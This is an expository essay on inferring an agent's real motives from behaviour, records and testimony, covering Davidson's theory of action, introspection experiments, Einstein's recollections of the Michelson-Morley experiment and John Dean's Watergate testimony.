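# How far behaviour and records can reveal an agent's real reasons

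## What does it mean to find an agent's real reason?

An agent's real reason for an act is the consideration that moved the agent to do it. It can differ from the reason the agent gave, and from other reasons the agent had at the time. For example, a woman vacuums her house at seven in the morning. She will have no time later in the day, and she knows the noise will annoy the man next door, who has been inconsiderate to her for years. She regards both facts as reasons to start early. She may have acted on both, or on only one, in which case the other is a reason she had but did not act for. This example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016).

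The vacuuming alone can't show which reason it was, because the hour, the noise and the clean floor would be the same either way. Historians face the same problem when they ask why a government went to war, as do judges when they must decide whether an employer dismissed someone for bad work or for joining a union. Researchers who study AI systems now face it too, because a system can produce the output its developers wanted by a process they did not want. "Agent" here means any person, institution or machine whose behaviour people explain by reasons.

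### Having a reason and acting for it

The American philosopher Donald Davidson put this difference at the centre of the philosophy of action with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Someone can have a good reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. A mere list of the agent's reasons leaves out, in Davidson's words, that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). The woman had a busy day ahead and she vacuumed at seven, but it doesn't follow that she vacuumed at seven because she had a busy day ahead.

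Davidson was arguing against a view that followers of Wittgenstein had made standard by the early 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, they held that explaining an action by reasons means showing how it fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that such an explanation is independent of causes. But the woman's act fits two patterns, since it would be sensible for a busy person or a spiteful one, and she may be both.

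Davidson held that the reason an agent acted for is the one that caused her to act. He called this a "primary reason", which pairs a desire, or some other favourable attitude, towards acts of a certain kind with a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch controls the lamp. A person may have several primary reasons for one act, and on his account only causation can single out the one she acted for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* treats this as the main motive for his theory.

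His argument for causation was largely that nobody had offered a workable alternative. It convinced most of the field. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning the earlier consensus so thoroughly that many philosophers now take the causal view as obvious. But there is a good objection. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a causal theorist can explain why the agent acted on one reason rather than the other only by adding that one reason was motivationally stronger. A philosopher who denies that reasons are causes can add the same thing, so the example does not decide between them. An investigator can mostly leave this dispute to the philosophers. She needs the contrast between the reason that moved the agent and the reason the agent had but did not act on, and both sides of this particular argument accept that contrast.

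Causing an act is also not enough to make something the agent's reason for it. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber realises that he could loosen his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief together caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he never chose to let go. Speaks points out that Davidson's 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason. To make them sufficient, one would have to add that the reason caused the act "in the right way", and nobody has found it easy to say what that way is. An investigator who proves that a wish set off a chain of events ending in the act has therefore not yet proved that the agent acted on the wish.

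A person can act for a reason even if she would have done the same thing without it. Suppose the woman did vacuum at seven out of spite. If the neighbour had been on holiday, she might still have vacuumed at seven because of her busy day, a reason that played no part in what she actually did. It is useful to test whether she would have acted without the spite, but even if she would have, she may still have acted out of spite.

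### Justifying reasons and motivating reasons

When people ask for the reason behind an act, they may want to know whether the act was good or what led the agent to do it. A justifying reason (philosophers usually say "normative") is a fact that counts in favour of the act. A motivating reason, the kind this report is about, is the consideration that actually moved the agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between justifying and motivating reasons with a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One justifying reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. This may also be her motivating reason. But suppose she is corrupt and introduces the tax to benefit her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The tax still reduces obesity, the arguments for it are as good as before, and she can make them in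 public without saying anything false about the tax.

The Chancellor's defenders and critics can both confuse her motive with the merits of the tax. Proof that the tax is good policy does not show why she introduced it, and proof that she introduced it for her husband does not show that it is bad policy. Her public case for the tax can be called a "rationalisation", meaning an account that makes an act look reasonable, whether or not it gives the reason that produced the act. (Davidson used the word more narrowly, for explanations that do give the agent's reason.) A rationalisation in the broad sense can be true, but its persuasiveness does not guarantee that it is, because a persuasive case for the tax was available whatever her motive.

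A motivating reason can also fail to justify an action because it is false. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona for being unfaithful, though she has not been. Her supposed infidelity is still the consideration he acts on. Some philosophers therefore distinguish a further category, the explanatory reason. The fact that Othello *believes* she was unfaithful explains the killing, but what he has in mind as he acts is Desdemona's conduct, not his own beliefs. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct the situation as the agent saw it. A historian who knows that a feared invasion was never coming can easily underrate the fear of it as a motive.

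### Nested and overlapping reasons

In the examples so far, the woman and the Chancellor each had one operative reason. Real cases are rarely that simple, and they differ from these examples in two ways that need different treatment.

Reasons are nested when each is a means to the next. O'Mahoney (2015), writing on method in *International Theory*, uses the example of a tariff, a tax on imports. Suppose a government raises a tariff on steel to protect domestic steelmakers, protects them to win votes in steel towns, and wants those votes to stay in office. Asking whether it "really" acted to protect the industry or to win votes sets up a false choice, because it did both, the first as a means to the second. The two answers conflict only if someone claims that the chain stops early, for instance that ministers cared about the steelmakers for their own sake. In that case, they would keep protecting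 the industry even after the steel towns had become safe seats, when ministers who wanted votes would lose interest.

Reasons overlap when several bear on the act at once and none is a means to another. The same government might want both to help its steelmakers and to punish a foreign rival. Heuer's *Motives and Interpretations* examines the essay "Will and Motive" by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who listed eight motives for writing it. The question interested him, he thought other philosophers had neglected it, and what he had read left him dissatisfied. He wanted to measure himself against important predecessors. He also suffered from a certain lack of willpower and hoped to understand his condition. These motives do not compete, and all eight could have moved him.

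When two candidate reasons overlap, the agent may have acted on A alone or on B alone. Both may also have moved the agent, either when each would have been enough by itself or when neither would have been enough without the other. Asking which was the real reason assumes one of the first two answers, so an investigator who takes the question at face value may never consider the rest. The woman's thoughts that the floor needs cleaning today and that she will be too busy later are two parts of one reason, though they can look like overlapping reasons. The second thought moves her only together with the first, and neither alone makes sense of the early start.

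An investigator can observe what an agent did but not the reason for it, and the same act is compatible with more than one reason. O'Mahoney calls this the fundamental problem of reason attribution. For example, a government could adopt the same tariff schedule to protect steelmakers or to punish a rival.

### Behaviour, records and testimony

Since nobody can inspect the reason directly, an investigator has to work from traces of it, and these come in three kinds.

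- Behaviour is what the agent did, including what the agent did on other occasions and what the agent refrained from doing. If the woman also vacuums at seven on days when her whole afternoon is free, the busy-day explanation looks worse.
- Records are what someone wrote down or stored at the time: letters, minutes, diaries, receipts, computer logs. The woman may have sent her sister a message that morning.
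- Later testimony is what the agent or a witness says afterwards, in a memoir, an interview or a courtroom. A month on, the neighbour complains, and the woman explains herself.

Claims about motive likewise differ by source. A recorded motive is a reason the agent stated or wrote down at the time of the act. A recollected motive is one the agent reports later, from memory. A reconstructed motive is one an investigator infers from the evidence, and the agent may never have stated it. If the message to the sister reads "busy day, getting the floors done early", that is a recorded motive. If the woman tells the neighbour in October that she was busy that day in September, that is a recollected one. If the neighbour reviews a year of mornings and concludes that she does it to annoy him, that is a reconstructed one, and it may draw on the message and her explanation as well as the mornings.

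None of the three is by definition the motivating reason. The message to the sister proves that the woman had the busy day in mind, and so *had* that reason, but not that she acted for it. A record has the advantage that later events cannot have shaped it, but its writer still had readers in mind, if only herself. O'Mahoney also discusses the separate question of whether private papers deserve more trust than public statements. With testimony, an investigator can ask follow-up questions. Davidson observed that people normally state their own reasons without consulting any evidence, and he accepted that they are sometimes wrong.

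### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Almost any document is consistent with several motives, so consistency is a poor measure of what a document is worth. A better one is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one motive was at work, divided by how probable it is if the rival motive was. With E for the evidence and A and B for the two motives, the ratio is

P(E if A) / P(E if B)

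An investigator multiplies the ratio by the odds she would have given before seeing the evidence, so a ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged.

Suppose a minister resigns. Motive A is that he objected to a new policy. Motive B is that he expected the prime minister to dismiss him within days and preferred to go first. He had both reasons but, to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only one moved him to resign. An investigator trying to find out which one begins by giving each a 50% probability.

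She then finds a diary entry in which the minister writes that his conscience will not let him defend the policy. Suppose the probability of writing such an entry is 0.8 for someone who resigns over a policy (motive A) and 0.6 for someone who resigns to avoid dismissal (motive B). The second probability is also high because the entry is flattering and easy to write. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so even odds become 1.33 to 1 and the probability of motive A rises from 50% to about 57%. The same result follows from imagining 100 ministers with each motive. 80 of those with motive A and 60 of those with motive B write the entry, so 80 of the 140 entries, or about 57%, come from ministers who resigned over the policy.

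Now suppose the minister writes instead that he drafted the policy himself, hid its costs from his colleagues, and cannot go on defending it. This would ruin him if it came out. Few ministers would write it down even if it were true and were their reason for leaving, so the probability of such an entry under motive A is only 0.3. Under motive B it is 0.03, because a man who merely wants to leave before he is pushed gains nothing by inventing a disgrace. The ratio is 10, and the probability of motive A rises to about 91% (30 diaries out of 33).

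The damaging entry is less probable than the flattering one under either motive, but it is much stronger evidence. Investigators who ask only whether someone with motive A would write such an entry will rank the two backwards, because the flattering entry is more probable under motive A. They neglect how probable each entry would be under the rival motive.

With the same figures, if the investigator searches the diary and finds no damaging admission, the probability of motive A drops only to about 42%, because 70% of ministers with that motive would never have written one. The starting probability matters too. Had she begun by giving motive A a 10% chance, the damaging entry would have raised it to about 53%, a large increase but still close to even odds. The inputs are also estimates. A colleague who thinks guilty-sounding entries are more common than she supposes, and puts the probability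 under motive B at 0.15, gets a ratio of 2 and a probability of 67%. The calculation shows that they disagree about how people who leave to avoid dismissal write their diaries, but it can't settle who is right.

Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it also applies to evidence. Evidence that an agent had a reason is often plentiful, but it often shows almost nothing about whether the agent acted for it. Suppose a memo proves that the minister disliked the policy. He had both reasons, so he disliked the policy whichever one moved him. The memo is therefore about as probable under motive B as under motive A, and its likelihood ratio is near 1.

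A ratio can end up near 1 in two general ways. One is described by Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for how they score on it. A minister who expects historians to judge him by his diary will write the conscientious entry whatever his motive, so the probability of finding that entry under B rises towards its probability under A.

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. No amount of additional evidence of the same kind helps, because each piece multiplies the odds between the explanations by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

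## Do people know why they did what they did?

If the neighbour asks the woman why she vacuums at seven, he can't check her answer directly. She could be lying, but she could also be sincere and wrong.

Psychologists can test people's explanations of their own behaviour in a laboratory. They change one feature of a situation for one group but not for another, and keep everything else the same, so that any difference in behaviour comes from that feature. They then compare the feature's actual effect with what people say influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, 90 students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% of those who heard it said that it had lowered at least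 one of their ratings.

### The identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, when they tried and failed to influence shoppers' judgements of clothes through smell and noticed that the position of the clothes mattered instead. In the clearest version, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they looked along the row from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen every pair.

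When interviewers asked the shoppers why they had chosen that pair, nobody mentioned its position. Asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all said no, and most seemed to find the question confusing or bizarre. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons to prefer a stocking, but these pairs did not differ in any of them.

The result does not prove that every denial was false. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had made no difference, and nobody can tell which shoppers those were. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

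A shopper could even have been right about her reason. Suppose the last pair felt smoother to her and she chose it for that. She was mistaken about the stockings, but smoothness was still the consideration she acted on. Their position made them feel smoother to her, but she never counted it in their favour. She therefore reported her motivating reason correctly without knowing what had produced it. Similarly, an interviewer may prefer the last candidate of the day for her clear answers, without knowing that they seemed clearer because they came last.

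### Shared theories of what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for a reason, they judge what would plausibly cause such behaviour, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. This would explain how people can answer fluently and still be wrong. For example, suppose a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there, and gave the usual answer.

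In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here the brand Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had thought of Tide, they said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

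Shared theories can also lead people to reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who disliked him said that his accent and manner had put them off, when in fact they found his accent irritating because they disliked him.

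If people explain their own behaviour using shared theories, an outsider with the same theories should explain it just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. They asked women to read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre, and varied five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how much each detail had influenced them. A group of observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence someone.

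The experimenters correlated both sets of answers with the real effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects and the observers' guesses 0.98. The readers were much less accurate about the other judgements, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did no better. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so both groups judged that effect accurately. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

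### Reasons for choices nobody made

The stockings experiment doesn't show whether any particular shopper was wrong about her reason. In other cases an individual's account is plainly false. The most famous come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. His speech came from the left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, and when asked about the shovel he said that you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

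His answer is a confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. But he had an unusual brain. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that clinical cases do not settle what healthy people do, because nobody has established what a genuine report of one's reasons looks like to compare them with.

The same group had already produced confabulation in healthy people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give participants the face they had rejected, a copy of which was hidden behind the photograph they pointed to. Participants picked up the rejected face and explained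 why they had chosen it.

The researchers analysed 354 swaps, after excluding two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter fumbled it. Participants noticed only 46 swaps (13%) at the time. The total rose to no more than 26% when the researchers included swaps identified in a long interview afterwards, in which they described the trick and invited participants to pick out the photographs that might have been swapped. Making the two faces less alike did not help. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people spotted no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a thing on them. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

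Some of the explanations could not have been true. One participant picked a blonde woman, received the photograph of a dark-haired one, and said that she had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations evidently drew on the original choice, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the swapped photograph. Many answers were too general to assign to either face. Independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. In the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues used a computer to compare explanations from a second experiment, with 80 people and a similar detection rate (27.5%), and again found very few differences.

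The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason that they never had, but not how often they do so when nobody has swapped the photographs. It therefore doesn't support the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and anyone who thinks a report is truthful has to argue for it. The choice was also trivial, a few seconds' preference between two strangers' faces, and people may form no definite reason for it. The results do imply that an investigator can't tell a confabulated reason from a real one by how it sounds. If both kinds of report are equally detailed and confident, detail and confidence have a likelihood ratio near 1.

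People can also mistakenly reject an option they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it by an incorrect movement. They were very confident in rejecting it, and this changed their later preferences.

### What the critics said

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. They also argued that no evidence could refute the position as stated, because Nisbett and Wilson could count a wrong report as support and explain a correct one as the result of applying a good theory. Smith and Miller objected to the statistics too. They reanalysed the job-application study and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's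 correlations for that study compare group averages, which can hide how well each woman's report matched her own judgement.

Agreement between participants and observers cannot show that participants lack access to their own mental processes. A driver who says that she stopped because the light turned red could know this directly, even if a passer-by infers the same explanation from seeing the light. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes this objection. It also argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their data do not hold up when analysed for "demand characteristics", the cues in an experiment that suggest which answer the experimenter wants.

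Nisbett and Wilson had admitted part of this themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results are a poor guide to how often people err in daily life. Their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that their studies did not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people trained to observe themselves and interrupted in the middle of a decision. Ten years later, in a passage that Johansson and colleagues quote, the psychologist Peter White judged that the original claim had "foundered, largely because it is at present untestable". He thought that refining the same experiments further would achieve little.

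Smith and Miller had recommended asking when people have access to their own thinking, rather than whether they have it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon took up that question in 1980, arguing that people report reliably on what they are attending to if they say it aloud as they go. For example, someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say that 24 times 30 is 720, 24 times 6 is 144, and the total is 864. Her remarks show the steps she took, even if she doesn't know how her memory supplies the products. A question asked afterwards is less likely to get a reliable answer, especially a "why" question about something she never attended to, because she then has to infer the answer. On this view, the shoppers couldn't have reported that position affected them, because they had no memory of it doing so.

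What people say while thinking aloud is limited evidence of their motives. Asking them to justify each step, as well as say it aloud, can change how they do the task. And a thought spoken aloud, like the woman's message to her sister, shows only that the person had the reason, not that they acted on it.

### Comparing what people choose with what they report

To find out whether someone acted on a consideration, researchers can watch how her choices change as that consideration varies. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two hypothetical rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers waited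 until after the choices to ask how much each feature had mattered.

The method estimates a weight for each feature from the choices alone. In the simplest model, the value of a home to someone is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x says how the home scores on a feature and each w says how much she cares about it. Take just two features, with scores from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 1.0. If she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, then A is worth 0.695 to her and B is worth 0.5, so she should take A. But many other weights would lead to the same choice. Choosing A shows only that size matters to her more than 1.8 times as much as the kitchen. The next pair of homes rules out some of the remaining possibilities, and 100 pairs allow a computer to find the weights that best fit all her choices.

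Some people choose by weighting each feature and adding up the results, but others look at only one feature or give equal weight to every feature they care about. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several models to each person and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, which probably made people look less aware of how they chose than they were.

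Participants then rated how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine inferred ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

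These correlations surprised the experts. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and others in the field, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

Morris and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had demanded. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and could earn money by working out that participant's weights. The participants had no such incentive, but their correlations were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people knew something about their own choices that an attentive observer with the same theories could not work out. This may be direct awareness or private background knowledge, such as a memory of having hated a small flat. Morris and colleagues doubt that background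 knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not claim to have ruled this out.

The conditions favoured self-knowledge. Participants saw named features in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and few people would be embarrassed to admit caring about a feature such as the kitchen. The weights were also inferred using a model that could be wrong about how someone chose, although Morris and colleagues expect such errors to make people look less accurate than they are. Researchers have since applied the same comparison to language models, AI systems trained to continue text.

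A weight also doesn't show the purpose behind it. Someone may know that she chose for size but be less clear about whether she wants the space for her children or to impress her sister. The experiment tests only the first step in this nested chain of reasons.

### Which reasons people report well

People report their reasons most accurately when they deliberately compared the considerations, especially if the options were clearly labelled and the question comes soon afterwards. They also do reasonably well when they have learned an explicit rule. Nisbett and Wilson found some agreement between how much weight experts said they gave to different factors and how much they actually gave, among clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares, but thought these experts might simply be reciting their training. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know their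 own plans, and whether they were pursuing a particular intention, better than an observer does. The woman's neighbour should therefore give some weight to her sincere statement that she planned the morning around a busy afternoon.

People are bad at recognising influences that they never treated as considerations, such as the order in which they saw the options, a general liking for someone, or the number of other people present. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that bystanders are less likely to help someone in distress when more people are there. Nisbett and Wilson report that Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept denying it.

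Denials like these are weak evidence. A manager who says that an applicant's accent played no part in her decision would probably say so whether it did or not. How she treated similar applicants without the accent is much better evidence. She may also prefer not to know whether the accent influenced her. According to *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the psychological research, people most often explain poor self-knowledge by saying that we repress or suppress what we don't want to face. But the shoppers had no such motive and still missed the effect of position, so an investigator can't assume that people with nothing to hide will be right about themselves.

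People's accounts of their reasons are not more reliable just because they think they know themselves well. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their own ratings of how introspective they were did not predict it.

In nearly all of this research, people explained themselves within minutes of acting. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped with time, because people would forget what had been in front of them and fall back on the usual explanations for such behaviour.

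## How reliable is a later account of one's own motives?

People can misreport their reasons within minutes of a choice. Memoirs and testimony come months or decades later, when the agent knows how things turned out and has often told the story before. Albert Einstein gave several inconsistent accounts of how he had arrived at special relativity.

### Did the Michelson-Morley experiment lead Einstein to relativity?

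Most physicists of the late nineteenth century thought light was a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that filled all space. If the earth moves through the ether, light on earth should take slightly longer to cover the same distance in some directions than in others. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in Cleveland by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two arms at right angles, and comparing them when they returned. They did not find the effect they expected. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, which does not require an ether. Under this theory, the laws of physics, including the speed of light in empty space, are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity.

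The experiment is good evidence for the theory, and many textbooks present it as the theory's origin. But it would support the theory even if Einstein had never heard of it, so the fact that it helps justify the theory doesn't show that it motivated him. Holton (1988), in *Thematic Origins of Scientific Thought*, adds that teachers had a reason to present the history this way, because students accept such a strange theory more easily if it starts from a clear experiment.

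Few documents survive from the years before 1905. In *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, van Dongen (2009) checks Einstein's later statements against the most useful of them, his letters to his fiancée, Mileva Marić. On 10 September 1899 Einstein, then a student, told her that he had thought of a way to investigate how motion through the ether affects the speed of light in transparent bodies. Later that month he wrote that he had read an article by the physicist Wilhelm Wien, which described 13 experiments on the ether and included two paragraphs on Michelson and Morley's. Einstein never mentions their experiment in his letters. In his 1905 paper he mentions "unsuccessful attempts" to detect the earth's motion through the ether, without saying whose they were.

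Holton and van Dongen quote these later statements:

| Date and occasion | When he learned of the experiment | What part it played |
|---|---|---|
| May 1921, talk at a Chicago school | As a student | It showed that everything on earth happens as if the earth were at rest |
| December 1922, lecture in Kyoto | As a student, in most translations | It started him on the way to the principle of relativity |
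| March 1942, letter to Michelson's biographer, Bernard Jaffe | After he was "pretty much convinced" of the principle | It strengthened his conviction |
| February 1950, interview with the physicist Robert Shankland | Only after 1905 | Other experiments "were enough" |
| October 1952, interview with Shankland | Not sure, but he had been aware of the result before 1905 | He was not conscious of any direct influence |
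| December 1952, message for the centenary of Michelson's birth | Before 1905, from a work by the physicist Hendrik Lorentz | "Rather indirect" |
| February 1954, letter to the historian F. G. Davenport | He can't remember whether he knew of it in 1905 | No role, or no decisive one |

Shortened quotations have made the contradictions in Einstein's accounts of the Michelson–Morley experiment look worse than they are. *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012) repeats two extremes that Holton had collected, that the experiment had "considerable influence" on Einstein and that it had a "negligible effect". The first comes from Einstein's letter to Jaffe, which adds that the experiment influenced him insofar as it strengthened his conviction. The second comes from a sentence that the chemist Michael Polanyi published with Einstein's approval. In context, the two statements are not far apart. But fuller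 quotation cannot reconcile Einstein's statement that he learned of the experiment as a student with his statement that he learned of it only after 1905.

Holton, who first published his study in 1969, concluded that the experiment had a small and indirect influence on Einstein. He separates Einstein's explanations of why physicists should accept the theory, which often used the experiment, from his accounts of how he reached it himself. In those accounts, Einstein gave more weight to a puzzle about magnets, which also opens the 1905 paper. Moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet, yet the physics of the day explained the two cases differently. Einstein also cited measurements of the speed of light in moving water and the small apparent shifts in the positions of stars as the earth moves.

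Holton argues that Michelson and Morley's result reached Einstein through Lorentz, who had saved the ether by supposing that objects moving through it contract by just the right amount. Einstein found this artificial, which gave him one more reason to doubt Lorentz's theory. Holton even speculates that Einstein would have produced relativity if nobody had done the experiment. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the experiment played no part, just as the woman's busy day doesn't show that she wasn't acting out of spite.

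Holton relied heavily on what Einstein said in his sixties and seventies. Van Dongen gives more weight to the Chicago talk of 1921. Einstein said there that as a young man he had wondered whether an experiment could reveal the earth's motion through the ether, and that he then learned as a student that others, Michelson in particular, had done such experiments. This account matches the letters of 1899, in which he has an idea of his own and then reads Wien's survey. It also suggests that he knew of Michelson's experiment before he was convinced of the principle of relativity, the reverse of what he told Jaffe. He gave much the same account in his Kyoto lecture 19 months later.

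Einstein wrote neither text himself. The Chicago talk survives in a typescript of a listener's shorthand. In Kyoto he spoke in German and without preparation, and his interpreter, Jun Ishiwara, later published an account in Japanese. In a preface quoted in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Ishiwara says that he is giving the gist in his own words. Translators also disagree about the crucial sentence in the Kyoto talk. In most versions, Einstein learned of Michelson's result as a student and concluded that it was wrong to think of the earth as moving through the ether. Ryoichi Itagaki translates the sentence as what Einstein would have concluded *if* he had known the result. According to the notes to the lecture in the Collected Papers, no other translator has followed him.

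Einstein may also have adjusted his story to his listeners. The *Introduction to Volume 12* of the Collected Papers suggests that he may have mentioned Michelson, a professor in Chicago, to please the local audience. In a 1931 speech he told Michelson, who was present, that his work had "paved the way" for relativity (*Einstein Discusses Revolution He Caused in Scientific Thought*, 1931). A polite guest would say this whether or not the experiment had influenced him, so the remark is weak evidence either way. The 1952 message is better evidence of what Einstein believed, because he played down the experiment even though the occasion was a celebration of Michelson.

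But Einstein could have believed his later account and still been wrong. Van Dongen points out that Einstein had once thought theories rest closely on experiment, but by then believed that physicists find the laws of nature through mathematical simplicity. He spent his later years on a unified theory that had almost no connection to experiments. Historians have found that these later beliefs also affected his recollections of how he developed general relativity, his theory of gravity, for which many more of his working papers survive. This makes it more likely that the same beliefs led him to underrate Michelson's experiment. Van Dongen treats the experiment as one of many influences, and doesn't return to the textbook story.

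The documents are better evidence of when Einstein learned of the Michelson-Morley experiment than of how much it influenced him. He had read Wien's article in 1899 and, by his own account, Lorentz's work of 1895, so he was almost certainly wrong in 1950 when he said that he learned of the experiment only after 1905. In his 1905 paper, he gave failed ether experiments as a group among his reasons. It is still unclear how much Michelson and Morley's added to the others. The Chicago and Kyoto accounts agree, but both are Einstein's own recollections from more than 20 years after the event, and they count for less than two independent witnesses would. *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) observes that when Einstein volunteered an explanation, he consistently stressed moving water and starlight over Michelson. In Chicago, however, he seems to have brought up Michelson himself.

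### John Dean and the White House tapes

Nobody recorded what Einstein was thinking in 1899, but there are tapes of some of the conversations that John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, described under oath in June 1973. A year earlier, burglars working for Nixon's re-election had broken into Democratic Party offices in the Watergate building, and Dean had helped conceal the White House's involvement. He gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings, which he had reconstructed with the help of newspaper cuttings. The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly taping his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings.

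The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury charged the burglars and two minor organisers but nobody more senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped there. Dean said that he had declined the credit and warned that the cover-up might one day unravel. Almost none of this is in the transcript. Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot this phrase and remembered compliments that Nixon hadn't given him. Dean had also predicted that nothing would "come crashing down", which is the opposite of the warning he remembered.

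Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 better. He had asked for it to tell Nixon how serious the situation had become, and he spent most of the first hour delivering a prepared report. He recalled the gist of that hour well, including his remark that there was a cancer close to the presidency. However, he also told the senators he had said the cancer would kill the President if nobody removed it, and that remark is not in the transcript.

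Dean almost completely forgot what was said after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined their meeting. Nixon said repeatedly that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars for their silence. Dean testified that he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair as he said this, but he dated the remark to 13 March, and it does not appear in the transcript for that day. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) open a review of research on memory for conversation with this testimony.

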